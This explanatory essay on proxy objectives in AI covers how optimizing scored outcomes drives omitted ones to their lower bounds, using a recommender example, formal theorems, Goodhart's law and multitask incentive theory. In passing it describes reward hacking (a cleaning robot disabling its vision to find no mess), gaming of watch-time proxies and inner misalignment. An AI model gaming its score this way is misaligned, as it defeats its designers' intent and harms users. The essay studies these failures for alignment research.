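# Proxy variables in objective specification and the outcomes they leave unprotected

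## Objectives, outcomes and proxies

An AI system that learns or plans needs an objective, such as a reward to collect, a loss to reduce or a score to raise. Designers write objectives in terms of things they can measure, but what they want from a system is rarely measurable, so they use a stand-in, or *proxy*. People used proxies long before AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when optimizing proxies backfires, Neth gives everyday examples: people care about education and measure test scores, care about health and count steps, care about welfare and track GDP. Each proxy is related to the real aim but misses part of it. A system that works hard at raising the proxy can damage the part it misses, even when the system does exactly what its designer told it to do.

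### Four outcomes, two of them scored

Economists call the party whose interests are at stake the *principal* and the party that acts on its behalf the *agent*. In AI, the principal is the person or body whose interests the system should serve, such as a user, designer or company. The agent is the system, which chooses actions to score well. *True value* is how good a state of the world is for the principal, counting everything the principal cares about. An *outcome variable*, or outcome, is any feature of the world that affects true value.

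*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies these ideas to a recommender system that ranks content for a platform's users. The system's designer is the principal and cares about four outcomes, but gives the system an objective that includes only two of them.

| Outcome | How hard it is to measure | Scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue (watch time or clicks) | Straightforward | Yes |
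| Engagement quality (meaningful interactions) | Possible, but costly | Yes |
| Content diversity | Possible, but costly | No |
| Community well-being | Extremely hard | No |

The *outer objective* is the reward, loss or score that the designer specifies, whatever goal the trained system ends up with. Here it is the score built from revenue and engagement quality. These two are *proxy variables*, measurable variables that are scored in place of true value. Content diversity and community well-being are *omitted outcomes*. R, Q, D and W denote the four outcomes in the order of the table. True value is a function U(R, Q, D, W), but the outer objective is a function of R and Q alone, so a collapse in D lowers U without changing the score.

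Diversity and engagement quality are about equally hard to measure in this example, yet the designer scores engagement quality and omits diversity. An omitted outcome can therefore be measurable. The platform might log diversity every day and show it on a dashboard, but diversity would still be omitted as long as it had no effect on the system's score. An *unmeasured outcome* is an omitted outcome on which nobody collects data, and community well-being is probably one. Unmeasured outcomes are harder to add to the objective, because a designer who already logs diversity can see it fall and quickly add a term for it, while somebody would first have to invent a measure of well-being.

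Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suppose that the platform starts from a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high and so have room to fall.

### From broad aims to a reward

A designer who cares about four things but ends up scoring only two usually gets there through more than one decision. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) lays out steps for turning a plain-language task into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to collect reward. Shi and Knox want people without expertise in the field to be able to follow the steps, which they illustrate with a car trip.

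The designer first lists everything the trip should achieve and asks why each item matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, so "minimize time" replaces them as a *fundamental objective*. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" matter because they reduce collisions and passenger discomfort. Next, the designer chooses a measure for each fundamental objective: trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars, a passenger satisfaction score and, for collisions, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Shi and Knox call these measures "outcome variables", but several are plainly proxy variables. Peak acceleration, for example, registers hard braking, which tends to accompany danger but can occur without a collision.

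This usually leaves more candidates than a designer would want in a reward, since each takes resources to measure and many overlap. Shi and Knox have the designer draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it causally affects, mark the ones the reward must account for, and look for the set that covers them using the fewest resources. A variable is covered if the reward includes it, or if it has at least one direct cause in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm finds the best such set exactly. The reward is then a weighted sum of the chosen variables, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the designer sets the weights by choosing between pairs of hypothetical trips. The method constructs each pair so that the choice rules out roughly half of the remaining range of weights.

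The procedure would probably help with the recommender, because asking why engagement matters is a good way to get community well-being onto the list. But an outcome can be lost at any stage, starting with the list, which includes only what somebody thought of. At the measurement stage, Shi and Knox assume that some set of measurable variables captures each fundamental objective. If no such set exists, they suggest breaking the objective into more concrete parts or redefining it. A designer who redefines community well-being as a low number of user complaints is no longer pursuing well-being, even though the design document still uses the term.

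Outcomes can also go unprotected when the graph is missing a cause. Suppose the designer draws well-being as the effect of only content diversity and hostile comments. Scoring those two then covers well-being, and an expensive survey looks redundant. If compulsive late-night use also lowers well-being but the graph has no arrow for it, the algorithm will still return a cover that is valid for that graph. The weights cannot correct the omission, because the person choosing between two hypothetical cases compares them only on the selected variables and cannot object to other differences. Shi and Knox offer algorithms and proofs but no trials on trained agents, so how often careful designers lose outcomes in these ways remains an open question.

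### Why outcomes drop out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare incomplete objectives in AI to incomplete contracts, a familiar subject in economics. Contracts are incomplete because drafters make mistakes, because some terms would be hard to enforce, or because thinking through and writing down every contingency costs too much. They trace incomplete objectives to similar causes: designer error, sources of value that are hard to measure, and the cost of engineering.

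Community well-being is left out of the objective because nobody has a good way to measure it. Other outcomes have a good measure, but it takes too much time and effort to use as often as training needs it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but the robot can't do this for every item. Similarly, a platform can occasionally survey users about whether the feed was worth their time, but its ranking system makes choices every second.

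Delayed outcomes cause a similar problem. If a community deteriorates over two years, the behavior of a system that learns from today's clicks will be established long before the evidence is available. When a designer cannot observe a variable during training, Shi and Knox recommend substituting observable causes further upstream. This is sensible, but it again makes the objective depend on every arrow in the causal diagram being correct.

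An objective can also omit outcomes that its designer never considered. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. A designer who anticipates this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or gouge a wall, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Unforeseen outcomes are arguably the worst case for the principal, because nobody knows to monitor them. A designer who leaves out well-being because it is hard to measure at least knows about the gap and can monitor the community by other means.

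### Three kinds of imperfect proxy

Neth distinguishes three ways in which a proxy can fall short of true value. A *subset proxy* includes only some of the outcomes that matter, as the recommender's objective does. A proxy can also include every outcome that matters but weigh them wrongly. Neth's example is someone who knows that value has the form αx + βy, but has no idea what α and β are, and so uses x + y. Finally, a *correlated proxy* scores a variable that matters only because it tends to vary with true value, as when a platform that wants satisfied users scores minutes watched.

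An agent will accept different trades depending on whether its objective underweights an outcome or omits it. Suppose one unit of diversity is worth three units of revenue to the principal, but the agent's objective weighs the two equally. The agent will give up a unit of diversity for anything more than one unit of revenue. The principal loses whenever the gain is less than three units, but the loss is limited because the agent will refuse to give up a unit of diversity for less than one unit of revenue. If the objective omits diversity, the agent will give up any amount of it for any gain in revenue, however small. Amodei and colleagues make the same observation about robots, which might cause major disruption if it brought "even a tiny advantage" on the task.

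An agent may find ways to raise a correlated proxy that do nothing for true value. Autoplay, for example, adds to minutes watched after the viewer has fallen asleep. For proxies that an agent can game, Shi and Knox recommend scoring several at once, chosen so that raising all of them together brings behavior close to what the designer wanted.

Real objectives mix the three kinds of proxy. A designer who scores clicks because they bring in ad revenue is using a correlated proxy for one outcome. The designer's objective also omits two other outcomes, and its weights may be guesses. Neth focuses on subset proxies because limits on measurement produce them so readily, and adds that correlated proxies fit the same mathematical model if some of its assumptions are relaxed.

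### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers distinguish a badly chosen objective from a badly learned one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses *outer alignment* for the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. *Inner alignment* concerns the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues one. The paper's example of an inner failure is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors, the agent may head for red objects instead. According to *Outer Alignment* (markovial, Pace and Dakara), both failures can occur together, and even experienced researchers often cannot tell them apart. Leaving an outcome out of the objective is an outer alignment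 problem. Amodei and colleagues write that a wrong objective can lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". For example, a recommender that had learned perfectly to raise revenue and engagement quality, and had no other goals, would still have no reason to spare diversity.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known warning about proxies came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down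 "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and was surprised when social scientists took it seriously.

Goodhart's remark concerns correlated proxies. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, which nobody in the example values for their own sake. Ring sales might predict births a year or so later, for good reasons, but a government that restricted them to slow population growth would find that couples married without rings or had children without marrying. Marilyn Strathern wrote the version that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, and later writers have split the law into several variants.

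Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr described a problem closer to omission in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In one of his examples, a university hopes for good teaching but rewards research. Even if publications were an excellent measure of research, the problem would remain, because the university doesn't reward teaching.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the point mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), observing that a system that optimizes over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If lowering an unscored variable raises the score even slightly, stopping early leaves the score lower than it could be, so the agent continues until some outside limit stops it. When the principal cares about that variable, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".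 The qualifier "often" matters because the system has no particular reason to change an unscored variable that does not affect the score.

Two years later, Amodei and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in machine learning, *negative side effects*. They wrote that an objective covering only one task implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in the environment. They distinguished this from *reward hacking*, in which the agent games the score, like a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. They expected side effects to be bad on average because the existing state of things may already reflect what people want, so disturbing it is more likely to hurt than to help. This reasoning fits the broken vase better than the recommender, because the vase just happens to stand in the robot's path, while varied content takes up screen space and attention that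 the ranking system could use to earn revenue.

Leaving an outcome out of the objective is not always harmful. Neth points out that proxies let people make decisions when true value is too complicated to measure, and that the proxy and true value can sometimes reach their maximum together. Neth uses the term *proxy failure* for cases where raising the proxy eventually lowers true value. A department that rewards publication counts may get better research at first, but later get many papers that are variations on one another. Whether the recommender fails in the same way depends partly on *optimization pressure*, or how hard the agent searches for high scores. It also depends partly on whether diversity and well-being are *exposed*, meaning that the agent can harm them and no objective, constraint or check counts against the harm.

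## How a fixed objective uses up what it omits

In a recommender's feed, content diversity competes with ad revenue for screen space and attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this competition mathematically to work out what happens to omitted outcomes when an agent pursues the same objective indefinitely, and under what conditions the principal would have been better off without the agent.

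### The resource model

The model describes a state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each outcome. True value U(s) rises whenever one outcome rises and the others stay the same. The principal gives the agent a score that depends on only J of the outcomes, where J < L, and likewise rises with each of them. For the recommender, L = 4 and J = 2.

The agent cannot bring about every state. Each outcome i has a lower bound bᵢ, the worst level it can reach. The agent also faces a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases strictly with every outcome, so raising any outcome uses some of a shared resource and lowering it frees some. The resource could be money or staff time. For the recommender, it is users' attention and screen space. The model also assumes that U, C and the score are continuous, so a tiny change in an outcome never makes any of them jump.

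The agent starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, passing only through states that the constraint and the bounds allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the score eventually climbs to the highest level available, or grows without limit if there is no highest level. They assume nothing else about the agent's route or algorithm. The objective stays fixed throughout. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the agent's impact or let the principal revise the objective, and the principal does better.

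### Why omitted outcomes end at their lower bounds

According to Theorem 1, if the agent's changes settle on a final state, every omitted outcome is at its lower bound there. If the recommender had settled on the highest-scoring state it could reach while content diversity was still above its bound, it could reduce diversity slightly without changing the score, which does not depend on diversity. This would free some attention, because C increases strictly with diversity. Since C is continuous, the recommender could use that attention for some small increase in revenue, which would raise the score. This contradicts the assumption that it had already reached its highest score, so diversity must be at its bound. The same argument applies to every other omitted outcome.

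Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, describes the result by saying that the system will take whatever resources were supporting an omitted outcome and use them elsewhere.

The argument does not depend on how much the principal values diversity. As Neth points out, the proof requires only the score, not true value, to rise with every outcome. For Theorem 1 at least, this answers a NeurIPS referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper who saw no justification for assuming that true value always rises with each outcome. Past some point, more diversity may well make a feed worse, but the agent would remove the useful diversity along with the excess.

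For the same reason, the theorem can apply to correlated proxies. Suppose a platform cares only about user satisfaction but scores only minutes watched. If keeping users satisfied uses resources that could produce more minutes, satisfaction ends at its lower bound, even if the two were correlated before anyone optimized for minutes. Neth suggests this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimization pressure.

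Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that Theorem 1 is not surprising and that the final state may not be bad. The principal loses on the omitted outcomes and gains on the scored ones, and the theorem does not establish whether the gain outweighs the loss.

### The recommender in numbers

In their recommender example, true value is the sum of the four outcomes, U = R + Q + D + W, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Because of the squaring, each additional unit of an outcome takes more attention than the last. Raising diversity from 1 to 2 takes 3 units of attention, while raising it from 6 to 7 takes 13. A sum of squares increases with each outcome only from zero upward, so we take zero as the lower bound for all four.

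Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no starting figures. Suppose the platform starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with low revenue and engagement quality but high diversity and well-being, and the agent's score is R + Q. The squares add up to 80, which leaves 20 units of attention unused. The table shows one route the agent might take from there.

| Stage | (R, Q, D, W) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
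| Spare attention all in use | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best state for the principal | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| True value back where it started | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True value rises and then falls because the outcomes' *sensitivities* change as the agent shifts attention between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term for roughly how much true value one more unit of resource would add if the agent put it into a given outcome. Formally, sensitivity is (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which equals 1/(2sᵢ) in this example. At the start, a unit of attention adds three times as much true value when it goes to revenue as when it goes to diversity, so the principal should welcome the shift. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and shifting attention can't raise true value any further. By (7, 7, 1, 1), a unit of attention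 would add seven times as much true value if it went to diversity, but the agent keeps moving attention toward revenue because that raises the score.

The principal falls below the starting value only at the very end. Between the last two rows of the table, the agent gives up the last unit of diversity and the last unit of well-being, and its score rises by only 0.14, or about 1%. A designer who looked only at the score would probably think the system had leveled off.

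Suppose instead that the platform starts at (2, 2, 4, 4), perhaps because its community was already in poor shape. The agent ends at the same final state as before, with diversity and well-being at zero, but this time true value rises from 12 to 14.14. Theorem 1 applies equally to both platforms, so it is not enough by itself to show that an agent will do harm.

The final true value also depends on how many outcomes the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot their example for every pair of scored outcomes, and in each case true value eventually drops below its starting level. With the figures used here, any pair ends at 14.14, because the four outcomes enter the sum and the constraint in the same way. Scoring only one outcome would lead to a final value of 10, and scoring three would lead to 17.32, which is higher than either starting point even though the fourth outcome would still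 fall to zero.

### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender example, the loss is small because no outcome can fall below zero. Theorem 2 covers cases where outcomes can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u-costly* if true value ends up at or below the level u as the score approaches its maximum. They identify two conditions under which optimization is u-costly for every u, however low, and for every proxy that omits something.

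The main condition is *compactness*. For any level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true value of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. This set is defined without the lower bounds on outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe compactness loosely as the requirement that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The other condition is that at least one omitted outcome has a low enough lower bound, and how low depends on u.

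To see why these conditions are enough, call a feasible state acceptable if its true value is at least u. By compactness, some acceptable state has the highest score among acceptable states. From that state, the agent can reduce an omitted outcome a little and use the freed resource to increase a scored one, as long as the lower bound leaves room. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it cannot be acceptable. An agent whose score keeps approaching the maximum will therefore eventually exceed the best acceptable score and stay above it, after which true value remains below u.

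Neth's two-outcome example shows the role of the lower bound. True value is x + y, but the agent's objective counts only x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Because 2ʸ is never negative, x can't exceed about 4.32, however much y the agent gives up. Neth sets the lower bound of y at zero. The other rows show what would happen with bounds below zero.

| Lower bound of y | Highest x the agent can reach | True value there |
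|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −1,000 | 4.32 | −995.68 |

Moving the bound from zero to −1,000 lets the agent add about 0.07 to its score, and the principal loses almost 1,000 units of value as a result.

Compactness is a fairly abstract condition, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more familiar one that implies it. As the Alignment Newsletter summarizes it, each outcome has diminishing returns that shrink toward zero as the outcome grows; the resources needed to raise an outcome, and the value of raising it, do not depend on the levels of the others; and each unit of any outcome takes at least some fixed amount of resources. Diminishing returns are common, so the first part seems reasonable for many outcomes. The independence requirement is harder to accept. On a real platform, for instance, diverse content is probably worth more to a community that is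 getting along well.

If compactness fails, some proxies are harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the principal gains from every trade. If the proxy were x instead, each trade would lose the principal one unit of value, and the agent would keep trading until y reached its lower bound. So without compactness, a proxy is not guaranteed to cause harm, but it still can.

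The recommender example does not quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as doing so. Their constraint squares diversity, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. An agent that maximizes R + Q would therefore stop lowering diversity at zero even if the lower bound were −1,000, and true value would still end at 14.14. The example shows true value rising and then falling, but not falling without limit.

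A referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper thought that readers might take the theorems to show more than they do. The referee restated Theorem 2 as the claim that moving arbitrarily far must do arbitrary damage unless there is a way to move that far without doing it. This understates the theorem a little, since it also establishes that the damage occurs for every incomplete proxy and every algorithm. But the referee is right that most of the conclusion is already contained in the assumptions that outcomes can fall without limit and that nothing can make up for it.

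### Two objections to compactness

The first of Neth's two objections is that the sufficiently low bounds may not exist. In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and a lower bound of zero, the agent raises true value from 4 to 4.25 for a principal who starts at (2, 2), though it would have done great harm if y could have fallen further. For a principal who starts at (3, 3), the same agent lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one principal gains and the other loses.

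How much this matters depends on the outcome. Content diversity reaches its minimum when a feed shows the same item over and over. It is much harder to say how badly a community could deteriorate, and a designer should not assume that it is already close to its worst state.

Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any true value that has a minimum. Suppose nothing could be worse than −100 for the principal, and set u to −100. Every state is then worth at least u, so the set that has to be compact contains everything the resource constraint allows. That set has no lower bound, because giving up more of an outcome never violates the constraint, so it is not compact. Yet limiting how bad things can get does not improve the agent's trades. In the two-outcome example, Neth compresses true value into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. Compactness no longer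 holds, but the agent still ends up in the same corner, which the principal still ranks below more balanced states.

This objection seems decisive against compactness as a general account of proxy failure. One reason to think true value has limits is that unbounded values cause well-known problems in decisions under uncertainty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also reaches pessimistic conclusions while restricting true value to the range from −1 to 1. It defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between what the principal could expect from an agent that acts with no information and from a highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective. The paper then proves that a fully capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its objective contains a minimum amount of information about what the principal wants, and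 argues that this amount would be impractically large in realistic settings.

Marklund and colleagues' model does not divide the world into scored and omitted outcomes, and its main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome provides no information about any other. This is a strong assumption, since someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer much about blackouts elsewhere. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the required information would probably remain very large, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalization to later work.

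### Minimal and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that compare the agent's final state directly with other states. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true value is at its maximum, at least one omitted outcome is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the agent ends with all omitted outcomes at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it cannot end at the principal's best state. The recommender satisfies this condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), where diversity and well-being are both far above zero.

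Neth compares the outcomes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of them, and a fair settlement would not leave the others with nothing. This is plausible for most things people care about, but it is not a logical truth. In Neth's counterexample, one outcome takes eight times as much of the resource as another to reach the same level, and is worth half as much. The best state for the principal then has none of the first outcome, so an objective that omits it still leads to that state.

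Minimal Balance shows only that the principal misses the best state, and few principals start near it. Neth therefore adds *Actual Balance*, which compares the final state with the status quo. It holds if some omitted outcome starts above its lower bound and every feasible state in which that outcome is at its bound is worse for the principal than the status quo. If Actual Balance holds, the agent is certain to leave the principal worse off.

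Neth's wording makes this condition stricter than it has to be. Take the platform that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) with a true value of 16. If only diversity fell to zero, the best remaining state would be about (5.77, 5.77, 0, 5.77), which is worth 17.32. That is better than the start, so diversity does not meet the condition, and by symmetry neither does well-being. But the agent still leaves this platform worse off, because it drives both outcomes to zero, and no state with both at zero is worth more than 14.14. A weaker condition would be enough: the start must be better than every state where all the omitted outcomes are at their bounds. Neth uses this weaker version in the proof that Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. The platform that starts at (2, 2, 4, 4) fails both versions, as it should, since the agent improves it.

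The argument for Actual Balance is that the world is usually somewhat well-rounded already, and that things are often the way they are for a reason. Amodei and colleagues made a similar argument for expecting side effects to be harmful on average. Whether the argument holds for a particular platform is an empirical question. The designer of a feed that is already repetitive and hostile has less reason to believe in Actual Balance than the designer of a healthy one. But telling the two feeds apart requires information about diversity and well-being, the outcomes that the objective omits.

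The three conditions also differ in what they assume about true value. Compactness requires it to be a quantity on a numerical scale. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from better to worse, which can have gaps. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Someone who doubts that community well-being can be measured by a number can still accept that a platform with none of it would be worse than the present one.

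### How much the principal loses

Neth defines two measures of *proxy loss* for principals who are willing to use numbers. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true value minus the true value of the agent's final state. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the starting state minus the true value of the final state. For both platforms, the highest feasible true value is 20 and the final true value is 14.14.

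| Starting state | True value at the start | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 | 16 − 14.14 = 1.86 |
| (2, 2, 4, 4) | 12 | 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 | 12 − 14.14 = −2.14 |

The negative figure is a gain. Neth uses ideal loss, which does not depend on the starting state, to decide whether a better objective is worth adopting. If measuring and optimizing all four outcomes would use up less than 5.86 units of value, either platform should do it, even though the narrower objective would already improve on the second platform's status quo.

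This comparison is useful only to a principal who can obtain a complete objective. Nobody has a good measure of community well-being, so many designers must choose between the incomplete objective and no agent at all. In that case actual loss is the relevant figure, and the two designers should make opposite decisions about the same system.

### Scoring every outcome with the wrong weights

Adding the missing outcomes to the objective helps only if their weights are high enough. Suppose the designer of the first platform adds diversity and well-being to the score, each with a weight w, while revenue and engagement quality keep a weight of 1. With w = 1/10, the agent ends at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), and true value falls from 16 to 15.48. With w = 1/7, it stops at (7, 7, 1, 1), and true value stays at 16. With w = 1/2, true value rises to 18.97. In this example, the designer can get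 the weights badly wrong and still raise true value.

Weighting outcomes incorrectly can do more damage than omitting some of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies objectives that score every outcome but trade them off differently from the principal. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no outcome can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states lie within some finite range, the paper proves that such an objective can drive true value down to a level η or lower exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less. For the recommender, the frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0), so an objective can rise with all four outcomes and still produce only ad revenue. That state is worth 10, less than the 14.14 that results from ignoring two outcomes.

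Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Some objectives that reward both would still lead the agent to buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They note that they have shown only that such objectives exist. They do not specify how likely a designer is to end up with any particular objective, so their result gives no reason to think that a designer who guesses the weights is likely to guess one of the worst.

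### Outcomes that cost the agent nothing

The proof of Theorem 1 depends heavily on the assumption that the resource constraint increases with every outcome. The referee who restated Theorem 2 also thought that assumptions of this kind were crucial, and restated Theorem 1 to show why: if moving in some direction makes more available in other directions, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. That condition does not hold for every outcome.

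Suppose the platform's designer also wants color-blind people to be able to read the captions. Suppose too that a readable color takes up no more space than an unreadable one and has no effect on how long people watch. Making captions harder to read would then free no attention that the agent could use to raise revenue, so the step in the proof that raises the score is no longer possible, and the agent has no incentive to reduce readability. It has no reason to protect readability either, so a redesign of the page might still ruin it by accident. But such an accident may not happen, and if it does, the agent has no incentive to make the damage as large as possible.

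For each omitted outcome, it therefore helps to ask what the agent could do with the resources that outcome now uses. For diversity the answer is clear, since every unfamiliar item occupies a slot that could earn revenue. For well-being it is less clear, because moderators cost money and removing an inflammatory post may lose clicks, but users who feel comfortable may stay longer, so some spending on well-being could pay for itself. The model rules this out because it assumes that every unit of any outcome leaves fewer resources, on net, for the others.

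The model also keeps the total resource fixed. A real recommender may increase it, for instance by making the platform good enough that people choose to spend more time there. If the limit on the sum of squares grew from 100 to 128, the agent's final state would be (8, 8, 0, 0), and the first platform would break even at 16 and gain with any further growth. Diversity and well-being would still be at zero, which would not satisfy a principal who regards some minimum level of well-being as non-negotiable. But true value in this example is a plain sum, so enough revenue can offset the loss of both.

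### The long run and the speed of decline

Both theorems describe where the agent ends up if it continues indefinitely. They don't cover how quickly omitted outcomes fall or the order in which things happen. Neth acknowledges this limitation and adds that any result about speed would require substantive assumptions about the optimization process.

On the route shown in the recommender table, the agent uses up the spare attention before it takes any from diversity or well-being. An agent that stopped at 90% of its highest possible score on that route would leave true value at about 18.9, well above where it started. But the theorems are equally consistent with an agent that first cuts diversity and well-being to zero, which lowers true value to 4, and only later learns to turn the free attention into revenue. This agent would reach the same final state, but its principal would be worse off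 along the way.

The starting state also affects the timing. From (2, 2, 6, 6), the interests of the principal and the agent coincide for a long stretch. If the platform had started at its best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), every increase in the score would have reduced true value. Neth notes that Actual Balance is compatible with both patterns. An early improvement is weak evidence that an objective is sound, because it may only show that the platform started with too little revenue.

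Another referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rejected the set-up altogether, objecting that it presupposes an agent able to do almost anything. The referee argued that engineers build systems for specific tasks and test whether an objective leads to acceptable performance before they rely on it. The conference's summary of the reviews also listed relevance to current real-world systems among the reviewers' concerns. The objection is partly right, because a system with limited abilities may stop far short of its highest possible score, and in the recommender example the principal is better off everywhere except in the last 1%. But Theorem 1 does not require general intelligence, and a ranking system that only fills slots in a feed can trade diversity for revenue. A different constraint could also put the turning point much earlier, so the 1% should not reassure anyone about real platforms.

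A result from Marklund and colleagues supports stopping short. In their model, a parameter they interpret as optimization pressure controls how far the agent may depart from a safe default behavior. Even when the designer can communicate very little about the true objective, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the principal does better than the default, provided that the safe defaults are not all equally good. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem does not specify the right level of pressure, however. In the recommender example, the best stopping point is a score of 10 out of a possible 14.14, and nothing about the score changes at that point.

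## Why effort moves to what is measured

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model, an agent lets omitted outcomes fall to free resources for the scored ones. Economists had already studied a similar problem in workplaces, where the limited resource is the worker's effort. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. Models with only one task per worker could not explain this.

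"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one affects work on the others. Its example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills that the tests cover. The same teacher could work harder and still neglect what the tests leave out.

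### How a bonus draws effort away

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker will do some work without a bonus, since people may enjoy working up to a point, but effort beyond that point is a burden. The tasks are *substitutes*, meaning that more effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. For example, a teacher who has spent the afternoon on test drills has less energy for marking essays.

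Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage puts one unit of effort into basic skills and one into creative thinking. Changing these amounts by x and y costs the teacher ½x² + ½y² + ½xy, where the last term makes the tasks substitutes. The school then starts paying a bonus for basic skills, the only task it measures. The teacher adds effort there until its marginal cost, x + ½y, equals the bonus per unit of effort. Creative thinking brings no bonus, so the teacher adjusts effort on it until its marginal cost, y + ½x, is zero. This gives y = −½x, so the teacher takes one unit of effort from creative thinking for every two added to basic skills.

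The table shows the result for several bonuses. The surplus is the value of the teaching minus the teacher's cost of effort. The bonus is not counted because it only moves money from the school to the teacher. A unit of basic skills is worth 1 throughout.

| Bonus | Effort on basic skills | Effort on creative thinking | Surplus if creative thinking is worth 1 per unit | Surplus if it is worth 2 |
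|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If basic skills and creative thinking are equally valuable, the best bonus is 0.5. A school that considered only basic skills would set the bonus at their full value, 1, and end up no better off than with a fixed wage. At a bonus of 1.5, teachers put no effort into creative thinking, the unmeasured task. If creative thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills, every bonus in the table does worse than a fixed wage.

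Holmström and Milgrom derive the general rule. When the worker doesn't mind risk or the measure has no random error, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one, which is ½ for the teacher. If the worker dislikes risk, random error in the measure makes the best bonus smaller still, because pay then depends partly on luck. But weak incentives can be best even without random error, as in the teacher's case, where the test scores had none and a fixed wage could still be best.

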